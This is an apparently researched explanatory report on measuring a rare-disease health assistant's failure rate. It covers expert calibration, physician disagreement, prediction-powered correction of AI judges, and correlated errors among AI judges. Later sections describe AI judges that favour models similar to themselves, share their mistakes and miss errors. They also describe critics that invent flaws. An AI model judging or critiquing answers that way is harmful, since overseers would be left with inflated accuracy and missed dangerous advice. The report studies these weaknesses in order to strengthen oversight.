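Specialists' stated confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the information seems rather than how good it is. In the wound study, more confident people were more accurate, so confidence can be useful, but the operator would have to test it against known answers before relying on it.

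### Test questions with known answers

The most direct check is to give candidates cases whose correct verdict is already known. This is difficult when the candidate knows more about the disease than anyone at the company. Colson and Cooke suggest taking questions from unpublished data, forthcoming reports, or new analyses of subgroups in existing data. For a rare disease, a hospital could supply old cases in which later tests established the correct verdict. The operator could also change the dose in an answer based on the drug's official prescribing information and see whether the candidate notices.

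Questions used to test experts have to closely resemble the real work. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people, and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field.

A short test excludes people who are guessing, but is much worse at separating good judges from mediocre ones. If the operator requires eight correct verdicts out of ten, someone guessing at random passes about 5 per cent of the time. A judge with 87 per cent accuracy passes 87 per cent of the time, but one with only 70 per cent accuracy still passes 38 per cent of the time. At 15 minutes per case, the test takes two and a half hours, a quarter of the time each of the health assistant's specialists can give in a month. Mixing one or two test cases into each month's work takes less of their time per month and lets the record build up.

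### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which uses test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn to decide how much weight each expert's opinion should get. It applies to numerical questions, such as how much of a drug an infant absorbs in 15 minutes. For both the test questions and the questions of interest, each expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

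The method then scores each expert in two ways. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the expert's stated probabilities fit the true values. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges are accurate, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. Three or more of ten would fall outside only 7 per cent of the time, and five or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges, because a wide range, such as 3 to 90 per cent for a drug's absorption, is probably right but not much help. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cut-off for statistical accuracy get no weight.

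In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi collected 49 studies that used the method, including one on haemophilia. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, although most studies had at least one such expert. To test the weights fairly, the researchers calculated them from about 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the combined opinions on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

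The advantage came from narrower ranges. Statistical accuracy was slightly lower on average with performance weights than with equal weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Cooke is also evaluating his own method. But another of the paper's tests supports the idea that some experts are consistently better than others. The researchers shuffled the experts' answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary if experts differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck.

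The weighting can exclude most of the experts. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, described by Colson and Cooke, nine experts answered 13 test questions, and only two received any weight. A health assistant with four specialists can hardly discard three of them based on ten questions. It could use the method for a few important quantities, such as the range of safe repeat doses, and write the result into a rubric. For ordinary verdicts, equal weights are a reasonable default until someone has a clear record of being unreliable.

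### How often physicians disagree

Qualified people also disagree with each other. HealthBench, the general health test that preceded HealthBench Professional, includes physicians' judgements about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. A median of two physicians judged each case.

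The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77 per cent of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases, so the physicians' agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variance in the yes-or-no judgements, and differences between criteria 15.8 per cent. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest raters would not have solved the problem.

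The remaining 81.8 per cent of the variation includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad answers, because the statistical model has no term for the answer itself. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. With two yes-or-no judgements per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the variation.

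Physicians disagreed more when a question was missing information than when the medicine itself was uncertain. Other physicians had already labelled some of the questions by whether they involved uncertainty and what caused it. The disagreement rate was 28.0 per cent for questions that lacked context or were ambiguously worded, 13.4 per cent for those where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 per cent for those with no uncertainty. Missing information may cause more disagreement because physicians can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but make different guesses about what a patient left out.

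These labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison did not adjust for differences in the criteria that physicians applied. Still, it suggests that a common rule for handling missing information could reduce disagreement with little effort. For example, if a parent does not give the infant's weight, the specialists need to agree on whether an answer may assume a typical weight. Otherwise, two specialists can disagree about the answer even though they would choose the same dose for the same infant.

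The study also tested whether physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. But it had no record of their specialties, so it inferred each physician's specialty from the kinds of case they had graded. On average, only 42 per cent of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred specialty. A language model had assigned the cases to specialties, and about 40 per cent of them were in family or internal medicine, where most physicians are competent. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect. The test also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two generalists who have never heard of a disease may agree on the same mistake. The result therefore doesn't justify sending rare-disease answers to any available physician.

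### How rater errors swamp rare failures

A disagreement rate can be turned into an error rate under some strong assumptions. Suppose that each answer has one correct verdict, that every rater errs with the same probability e on good and bad answers alike, and that raters err independently. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

2e(1 − e) = 0.225

This gives an error rate of about 12.9 per cent per rater. The rate may be different for the health assistant's specialists, who judge whole answers rather than single criteria, but this figure shows the size of the problem.

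In the running example, the assistant's true failure rate is 2.8 per cent. Specialists with this error rate correctly reject 87.1 per cent of the bad answers, or 2.4 per cent of all answers. They also wrongly reject 12.9 per cent of the good ones, or 12.6 per cent of all answers. The apparent failure rate is therefore 15 per cent, more than five times the true rate, and only about one in six rejected answers is actually bad. In a random month of 160 verdicts, the specialists would reject 24 answers, of which 20 would be fine. An AI judge trained on these verdicts would learn the same mistakes.

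If the operator knows the error rate, it can correct the estimate:

true failure rate = (apparent rate − e)/(1 − 2e)

For an apparent failure rate of 15 per cent, this correction recovers the true rate of 2.8 per cent. But the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the verdicts were perfect. It also depends heavily on e, the specialists' error rate. If e were actually 11.9 per cent, the same apparent rate would mean a true failure rate of 4.1 per cent.

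The operator can estimate e, the specialists' error rate, by having two specialists independently judge some randomly chosen answers, but this is slow. At twenty answers a month, it takes half a year to collect 120 pairs of verdicts. If 22.5 per cent of the pairs disagree, the error rate could still be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per cent. Single verdicts from fallible raters cannot reliably measure a failure rate as low as 2.8 per cent.

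### Repeating verdicts or judging new answers

Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 4.6 per cent

That is about a third of the error rate of a single rater. But if every answer is judged three times, the specialists can judge only 53 of the health assistant's answers a month. It is more efficient to get one verdict on each answer and a second only if the first specialist rejects it. A third specialist decides if the first two disagree. The table compares the three designs for 160 verdicts and a true failure rate of 2.8 per cent. The standard errors apply to the corrected failure rate and assume that the operator knows e.

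| Design | Answers judged | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict each | 160 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 3.8 points |
| Three verdicts each | 53 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 points |
| One verdict, with up to two more after a rejection | 127 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 points |

Rechecking only the rejected answers catches about one fewer real failure a month than relying on single verdicts, but it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. It does not catch bad answers that the first specialist approves, so the operator should still send a few approved answers to a second specialist.

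Repeat verdicts are less valuable when failures are common. If 30 per cent of the assistant's answers were bad, about three in four rejections based on a single verdict would be correct. One verdict on each of 160 answers would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for three verdicts on each of 53. The operator should then mostly seek verdicts on new answers, and repeat a verdict only when much depends on that answer.

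The benefit of a majority also depends on how errors are spread across cases. Suppose half of the cases are so easy that nobody errs, and all the disagreement comes from the other half. The same overall disagreement rate of 22.5 per cent then implies that each rater errs on 34 per cent of the hard cases, or 17 per cent of all cases. A majority of three errs on 13.5 per cent of all cases, compared with 4.6 per cent when errors are spread evenly. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement over borderline answers than over clearly good or bad ones. Part of that pattern is automatic, because they used the same votes to measure an answer's quality, but the real benefit of a majority is probably smaller than the table shows.

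Collecting more verdicts doesn't help with errors that the specialists share. If three specialists all learned a drug's dose from the same outdated guideline, they will approve the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look reassuring. When specialists disagree because information is missing, deciding how to handle the gap is better than paying for another opinion.

For many rare diseases, the operator can't find three qualified people. It can instead ask the same specialist to judge the answer again some weeks later, without showing the earlier verdict. This catches careless mistakes but not false beliefs. Such mistakes may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) only 53 per cent of the time. HealthBench has no repeated judgements by the same physician,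 so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between its physicians comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

When two specialists disagree, a conversation between them may settle the matter faster than a third verdict, especially if one of them overlooked something. The operator should record both verdicts before they talk. Otherwise a senior specialist may persuade a junior one, and the log will show an agreement that the operator can't use to estimate their error rates.

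### Experts who can judge part of an answer

A single answer may need several kinds of expertise. A parent whose child has a urea cycle disorder might ask about a missed dose, a new epilepsy drug and the signs of an emergency. A metabolic physician can judge the advice about the dose, and a neurologist can judge the choice of epilepsy drug, but each may be unqualified to judge the whole answer. The operator can send each part to a specialist qualified to judge it. One specialist's rejection is enough to reject the whole answer, but an approval covers only the part that specialist judged.

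Verdicts on parts also put bounds on the overall failure rate, even if nobody judges a complete answer. Suppose random samples show that 2 per cent of answers give a bad dose, 1.5 per cent miss an interaction and 1 per cent describe the warning signs wrongly. Apart from sampling error and wrong verdicts, the share of answers with at least one of these faults must lie between 2 per cent, if the faults overlap as much as possible, and 4.5 per cent, if they never occur together. This range excludes faults that arise only from the combination of parts, such as two doses that are safe separately but not together, so someone still has to read some answers as a whole.

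### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from experts who can say only that one option is wrong. Suppose the health assistant has to decide whether a child's weakness comes from a disease of the nerves, the muscles, the metabolism or the immune system, and each of four specialists knows one of these fields. For each case, the operator asks one of them, chosen at random, whether the disease belongs to their field. A yes gives the operator the correct answer, while a no rules out one option and is what machine-learning researchers call a *complementary label*.

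Let K be the number of options and A the model's accuracy. Consider only the cases in which the specialist said no. If the model's answer is right, the ruled-out option can't be the one it chose. If the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The share r of cases in which the ruled-out option is the model's answer is therefore:

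r = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

Suppose each question has four options, and the specialists rule out one option in each of 200 cases. In 20 of those cases, they rule out the option the model chose. Then r is 10 per cent and the estimated accuracy is 70 per cent. The operator also knows that those 20 answers are wrong. At this accuracy, about 40 of the other 180 will be wrong too, but the operator can't tell which.

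A complementary label, which rules out one option, gives less information than a full label, which names the right one. Matching the precision of a given number of full labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, this is 3.9 times as many, so 160 complementary labels are about as precise as 41 full ones. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues also combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one.

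They tested these estimates on multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers. On a set of medical exam questions, the estimated accuracy of a small OpenAI model averaged 92.9 per cent with 300 full labels and 92.7 per cent with 300 complementary labels. Its accuracy on the full dataset was 92.7 per cent. The standard error was 2.7 points with the complementary labels and 1.5 with the full labels. Combining the full labels with three times as many complementary ones reduced the standard error to 1.1 points.

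The method did much worse when there were many options and the model was weak. In one test, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and got about a fifth right. Even with 15 complementary labels for every full one, the estimate from complementary labels had a standard error of 16 points, compared with 7 for the estimate from full labels. The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise a model's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

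These experiments involved no specialists. The researchers generated the replies from the known answers, so the simulated experts never made mistakes and every wrong option was equally likely to be selected. With real people, both conditions can fail. If specialists choose which option to rule out, they may pick an absurd one that the model would never choose. Then r is zero and the estimated accuracy is 100 per cent, whatever the model's true accuracy. If they can see the model's answer and rule it out whenever it is wrong, a model that is 70 per cent accurate appears to be 10 per cent accurate. The operator therefore has to draw the option at random before contacting anyone and hide the model's answer from the specialist.

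Specialists still make errors when the options they judge are selected at random, and the formula multiplies those errors. If specialists give the wrong reply 12.9 per cent of the time, as in the calculation from HealthBench, some of them will rule out the correct option. That option is usually the one the model chose, so the estimated accuracy falls from 70 to about 62 per cent. *CLImage* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected complementary labels from people to train image classifiers, and found that the classifiers performed noticeably worse than with artificial labels. Errors in the labels were the main cause, and people were also biased in which options they ruled out.

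The method suits questions with a short, fixed list of possible answers, such as which group of diseases to investigate first. Yin and colleagues suggest rewriting some open questions in this form, but acknowledge that this won't work for all of them. For example, a parent who asks how much medicine to give in a repeat dose needs a specific amount, and a specialist who can only rule out a muscle disease can't help check it.

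## Correcting an AI judge with a few expert verdicts

The operator can get at most 160 specialist verdicts a month. An AI judge could grade all 20,000 rare-disease answers, but it will reject some good answers and accept some bad ones, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The operator can instead have the AI judge grade every answer and specialists grade a random subset, then use the average difference between their verdicts on that subset to correct the AI judge's total. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it reduces the number of specialist verdicts needed by much less than an operator might hope.

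### How the correction works

Suppose the AI judge rejects 1,000 of the 20,000 answers, or 5 per cent. As with the automatic flag in the earlier example, 300 of these answers are bad and the judge misses another 260, so the true failure rate is 2.8 per cent. The operator knows only the 5 per cent figure. It draws 160 answers at random. The AI judge rejects eight of them and the specialists reject five, so the AI judge's rate in this sample is too high by 3 in 160, or 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5 per cent gives a corrected failure rate of 3.1 per cent.

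This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Let s be 1 if the specialists reject an answer and 0 if they accept it, and let j be the same for the AI judge. If both grade n answers and the AI judge alone grades another N, the estimate is:

failure rate = average of j over the N answers + average of (s − j) over the n answers

The estimate is right on average however bad the AI judge is, because the second term measures the error in the first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance:

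variance = Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n

The first term is tiny because N is 19,840. The second depends on how often the AI judge and the specialists differ, which here is on 4.8 per cent of answers. The resulting standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The specialists' 160 verdicts alone have a standard error of 1.3 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the AI judge.

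The remedy is to give the AI judge less influence, using a weight λ:

failure rate = average of s over the n answers + λ × (average of j over the N answers − average of j over the n answers)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the specialists' verdicts. The best weight is Cov(s, j)/((1 + n/N) Var(j)), where Cov(s, j) measures how much the two verdicts vary together. In this example, the best weight is 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points.

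The operator could instead estimate how often the AI judge makes each kind of error and work backwards to the true rate, much as in the formula for specialists' errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference. The table applies the paper's formulas to the AI judge above, which catches 54 per cent of bad answers, and to a much better one, which catches 90 per cent and wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of good answers.

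| Method, with 160 specialist verdicts | Standard error, judge above | Standard error, better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Reversing the judge's error rates | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |

All these figures assume that the specialists are always right. The correction moves the AI judge's total towards the specialists' verdicts, so it carries over their false alarms too.

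### Why an AI judge at best doubles the value of a verdict

How much the AI judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. When it grades far more answers than the specialists do, the variance of the weighted estimate is close to:

Var(s − λj)/n = (Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j))/n

This variance is smallest when λ is Cov(s, j)/Var(j), which leaves Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n. The specialists' verdicts alone would give Var(s)/n, so adding the AI judge has the same effect as collecting 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen answers, no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same data. For the first AI judge in the table, ρ² is 0.14, so 160 verdicts combined with the AI judge's grades are as precise as about 186 verdicts alone. Grading more answers with the AI judge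 would barely improve the estimate.

Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. The proof first replaces each of the AI judge's verdicts with a probability r, the share of bad answers among all those that got the same verdict. In the example, r is 30 per cent for rejected answers and 1.4 per cent for accepted ones. Because there are only two possible verdicts, this replacement doesn't change ρ².

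Now use r to predict whether an answer is bad. With probability r it is, and the squared error is (1 − r)². Otherwise the squared error is r². The average is r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r², which simplifies to r(1 − r). If M is the mean of this over all answers, ρ² is the share of the variance that the prediction removes:

ρ² = 1 − M/Var(s)

Next, imagine a grader who calls each answer bad at random with probability r. This grader is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so its overall error rate is 2M. Dorner and colleagues show that if the AI judge makes at least as many errors as the model, this random grader does too, provided that the model and the judge are each right at least half the time. If the model's failure rate is θ, it follows that 2M ≥ θ. Since Var(s) is θ(1 − θ), this gives:

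ρ² ≤ 1 − (θ/2)/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1 − 1/(2(1 − θ)) ≤ 1/2

The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is therefore at most 2, so 160 verdicts are equivalent to at most 320. At a failure rate of 2.8 per cent, the limit is 311.

Real judges usually fall short of the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. It stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. The earlier studies they review rarely found a gain above 50 per cent.

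### A high agreement rate can hide a large bias

When failures are rare, how often an AI judge agrees with people is a poor guide to its quality, though developers often use it to justify the judge. A program that accepted every answer would agree with perfect specialists on 97.2 per cent of the health assistant's answers, more often than the AI judge in the example does, and it would report a failure rate of zero.

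The agreement rate shows how often an AI judge errs, but not whether it rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. If the true failure rate is 2.8 per cent and the judge agrees with the specialists on 95.2 per cent of answers, the measured failure rate could be anywhere from 2 to 7.6 per cent. It is 7.6 per cent if all the disagreements, 4.8 per cent of answers, are good answers that the judge rejects. It is 2 per cent if the judge accepts every bad answer and the remaining disagreements are good answers that it rejects.

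Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because the judge's bias can differ from one model to the next. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each question has two possible answers, and every model tested gets right all the questions the AI judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge then ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, because it marks a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

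Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which two sets of answers were equally good but the AI judge was biased. In one case with yes-or-no scores, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, a level researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". A standard test on the judge's raw scores still found a difference between the two sets about 37 per cent of the time, when it should have done so 5 per cent of the time. An operator should therefore apply the correction even when agreement looks excellent.

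### When the limit does not apply

An AI judge that is more accurate than the assistant can more than double the value of each expert verdict. If it makes half as many errors as the assistant, the limit rises from two times to four. The better judge in the table errs on 1.3 per cent of answers, compared with the assistant's 2.8 per cent, and makes 160 verdicts worth about 440. A more accurate judge is realistic where checking is easier than answering, as with the valproate warning, which a specialist could write down once. It is unlikely for the question about repeating a dose after an infant vomits, because the judge has probably learned no more about that than the assistant has.

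The limit also assumes that the operator samples uniformly. An AI judge that is worse overall than the model it judges may still be better on some topics, and sampling each topic separately could exploit this. Dorner and colleagues found that this seldom helps much. When GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model on the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiplier stayed below two in every subject. When the Claude model judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects.

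Methods that accept a little bias can also escape the limit. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the AI judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the expert labels make plausible. This can bias the estimate slightly while reducing its random variation. They report a mean squared error up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 per cent, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These improvements are useful but far too small to replace the specialists.

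Finally, the theorem is about estimating a rate, not finding bad answers. The answers the AI judge rejects contain as many failures as the flagged answers in the earlier example, so the judge is far more useful to this operator for choosing which answers to read than for estimating the failure rate.

### With very few verdicts

The formulas assume that the operator knows the best weight, but the operator has to estimate it from the same few verdicts. Arawjo cites work by Eyre and Madras, who found that with very few labels the correction can do worse than using the experts' labels alone. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, therefore reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition.

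This floor is a minimum number of labels, but the health assistant's labels would include too few bad answers. About two times in three, a random sample of 15 answers would contain no bad ones, so the specialists' verdicts would not show how often the AI judge misses them. Nearly half the time, the AI judge and the specialists would agree on all 15 answers, and the unweighted correction would be zero. Even the full 160 verdicts include only four or five bad answers, so the estimated weight is imprecise.

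The floor also limits how many groups of answers the operator can correct separately. At 30 verdicts per group, the specialists can cover five groups a month. That might be enough if the groups are kinds of question, such as doses, interactions and warning signs, but it is far too few if each of thousands of diseases needs its own group.

Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that an AI judge is worth using for this purpose when ρ² is at least 0.4, but not when it is below 0.2. At 0.4 or above, the judge raised the value of each label by a factor of about 1.6 on average. The first AI judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.14, which is below the lower threshold despite its 95 per cent agreement with the specialists.

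The operator also needs to develop the judge on different verdicts from those it uses for the correction. If it rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge reproduces all 160 of the specialists' verdicts, the judge will be more accurate on those answers than on the other 19,840, and the correction will be too small. Using 60 verdicts to develop the instructions leaves 100 for the correction.

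### Why a correction from common illnesses may fail

An operator with few specialists might work out the correction from common illnesses, where qualified judges are plentiful. Suppose the AI judge catches 80 per cent of bad answers there and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good ones. On rare diseases it still rejects 3 per cent of good answers, but it catches only 20 per cent of bad ones because it lacks the facts. If 10 per cent of the rare-disease answers are bad, the AI judge rejects 4.7 per cent of all rare-disease answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates from common illnesses gives an estimated failure rate of 2.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the true rate.

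AI judges' quality does vary this much between subjects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured quality as the share of right answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. Grading the same model's answers to exam questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 in mathematics but 0.18 in biology. Mistral Large scored 0.40 and 0.09, the latter statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

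Fiedler's main test reused corrections across models rather than topics. In one comparison, a correction learned on one model and applied to both gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. Reuse across topics can fail for the same reason, because the correction assumes that the AI judge's error rates are the same wherever the correction is applied.

Drawing the 160 verdicts at random from all rare-disease traffic avoids this problem for the overall failure rate, but not for any single disease. It also works only if the specialists can judge the cases they are sent. If they return 20 of the 160 as outside their field, those 20 represent about 2,500 answers a month. The AI judge may well be least accurate on these, and the operator should report that the corrected rate doesn't cover them.

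### Judges built from expert reasoning

Experts can also help improve the AI judge before it grades anything. Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of this kind, describes its approach in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its own staff and collaborators. The team interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then used the standards to label examples, and the developers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels.

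They tested this on news. One task was to rate the sources an answer cites. The experts sorted sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged outlets under state control. For comparison, two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote their own rating schemes from a short task description and unlabelled examples. The table shows how closely each system matched the experts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation to the experts' ratings, or no more agreement than chance.

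| Task | Judge built with experts | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The comparison favours the company's product because nobody had told the agents what the experts counted as a bad source. The agents' low scores therefore partly reflect a different definition rather than poor judgement. A fairer test would have given them the written standards, to see how much the labelled examples and later adjustments added. Even the expert-guided judge did poorly on whole answers, the result closest to what an operator needs.

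News sources are also an easier subject than rare diseases, because an AI judge can apply a rule about state-controlled outlets to thousands of articles, while a rule about one drug helps with only a few queries. Goldfarb and colleagues had not yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, which matters most in a dose. They also spent several hundred hours on interviews across all their fields, whereas the four specialists can give 40 hours a month. The operator could still use the method for habits that apply to every disease, such as asking for an infant's weight or recognising an emergency.

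OpenAI reported that the model that grades its medical benchmark, HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But that grader uses rubrics written by physicians, and most of the health assistant's queries have no rubric. Matching physicians' level of agreement is also a modest standard on questions where they often disagree.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) found only modest agreement between an AI judge and clinicians. They asked the judge which of two answers to a clinical case was better, using 576 pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians had agreed. The judge's overall preferences matched the clinicians' with a kappa of 0.58. On safety alone, kappa was only 0.31, almost the same as between the clinicians. When the researchers used AI judges to look for mistakes in their training data, the judges found only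 three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These error counts are tiny, but they suggest that an AI judge can share clinicians' general preferences and still miss the errors that specialists are there to catch.

### Why a panel of AI judges adds less than it seems

A second AI judge can catch a fact that the first one missed only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

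An AI judge accepts an assistant's mistake if the judge would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, which got no credit for knowing something the judge did not.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models with 90 per cent accuracy will agree at least 81 per cent of the time because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts this expected agreement. They had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tended to resemble the judges,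 but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

Choosing judges from different families is a sensible precaution, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it achieves little. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of c, the share of false claims that both accept is:

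p₁p₂ + c √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

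Suppose two AI judges for the health assistant each miss 46 per cent of the 560 bad answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives about 171 bad answers that both miss. If replacing one judge with an equally accurate one from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, that number falls to 157. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge misses only 30 per cent, it falls to 93. The operator should therefore put accuracy first and choose different families only among judges of similar accuracy.

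Adding more judges brings little benefit. If the votes of every pair of judges have a correlation of c, the average of k votes is only as precise as k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. At c = 0.36, nine judges are worth 2.3 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.8. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli that found a similar result for real models, with nine leading judges carrying about as much information as two independent votes.

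A panel can still serve as the AI judge in the correction, with its majority vote as j. Answers that split the panel are also good candidates for specialist review. But a unanimous panel cannot replace a specialist's verdict, and only the random sample can show how often unanimous panels are wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an expert. The operator asks two judges separately about a pair of opposite claims, such as "an infant who vomits a dose needs more than half of it again" and "the infant needs half of it or less". Exactly one claim is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they share an error. In tests on models' written verdicts, this method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that two models both accepted. It cannot catch the error if both judges accept the wrong claim about the dose and reject the right one,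 because their answers are consistent.

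## Using AI critiques to help less qualified reviewers

The operator cannot find more specialists, but it can hire pharmacists and general paediatricians. Few of them would notice a wrong dose for a urea cycle disorder on their own. With an AI critique, they could check specific suspected errors instead of searching a fluent answer for a mistake they have no reason to expect. Experiments since 2022 show that AI help can make reviewers more accurate, especially when they can look up the disputed facts. But reviewers in these experiments also accepted wrong answers because they trusted the AI.

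### How a critique helps a reviewer

The critic, a model that sees the question and the answer, lists suspected flaws and quotes the sentence containing each one. The reviewer tries to confirm the flaws, then decides whether the answer is acceptable. Suppose the health assistant suggests valproate for a child with a urea cycle disorder, and a pharmacist who has never dealt with the disorder sees nothing wrong. If the critic points out that valproate can raise ammonia levels, the pharmacist can confirm this in the official prescribing information within minutes.

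The method works here because the flaw is much easier to confirm than to find, and because the critique supplies a fact missing from the assistant's answer. Both conditions may fail when a parent asks whether to repeat a vomited dose. Models often make the same mistakes, so the critic may miss the error too. Even if the critic objects to the dose, the pharmacist may find nothing published that shows whether the objection is correct. Critics also invent flaws, and the reviewer has to be able to dismiss them.

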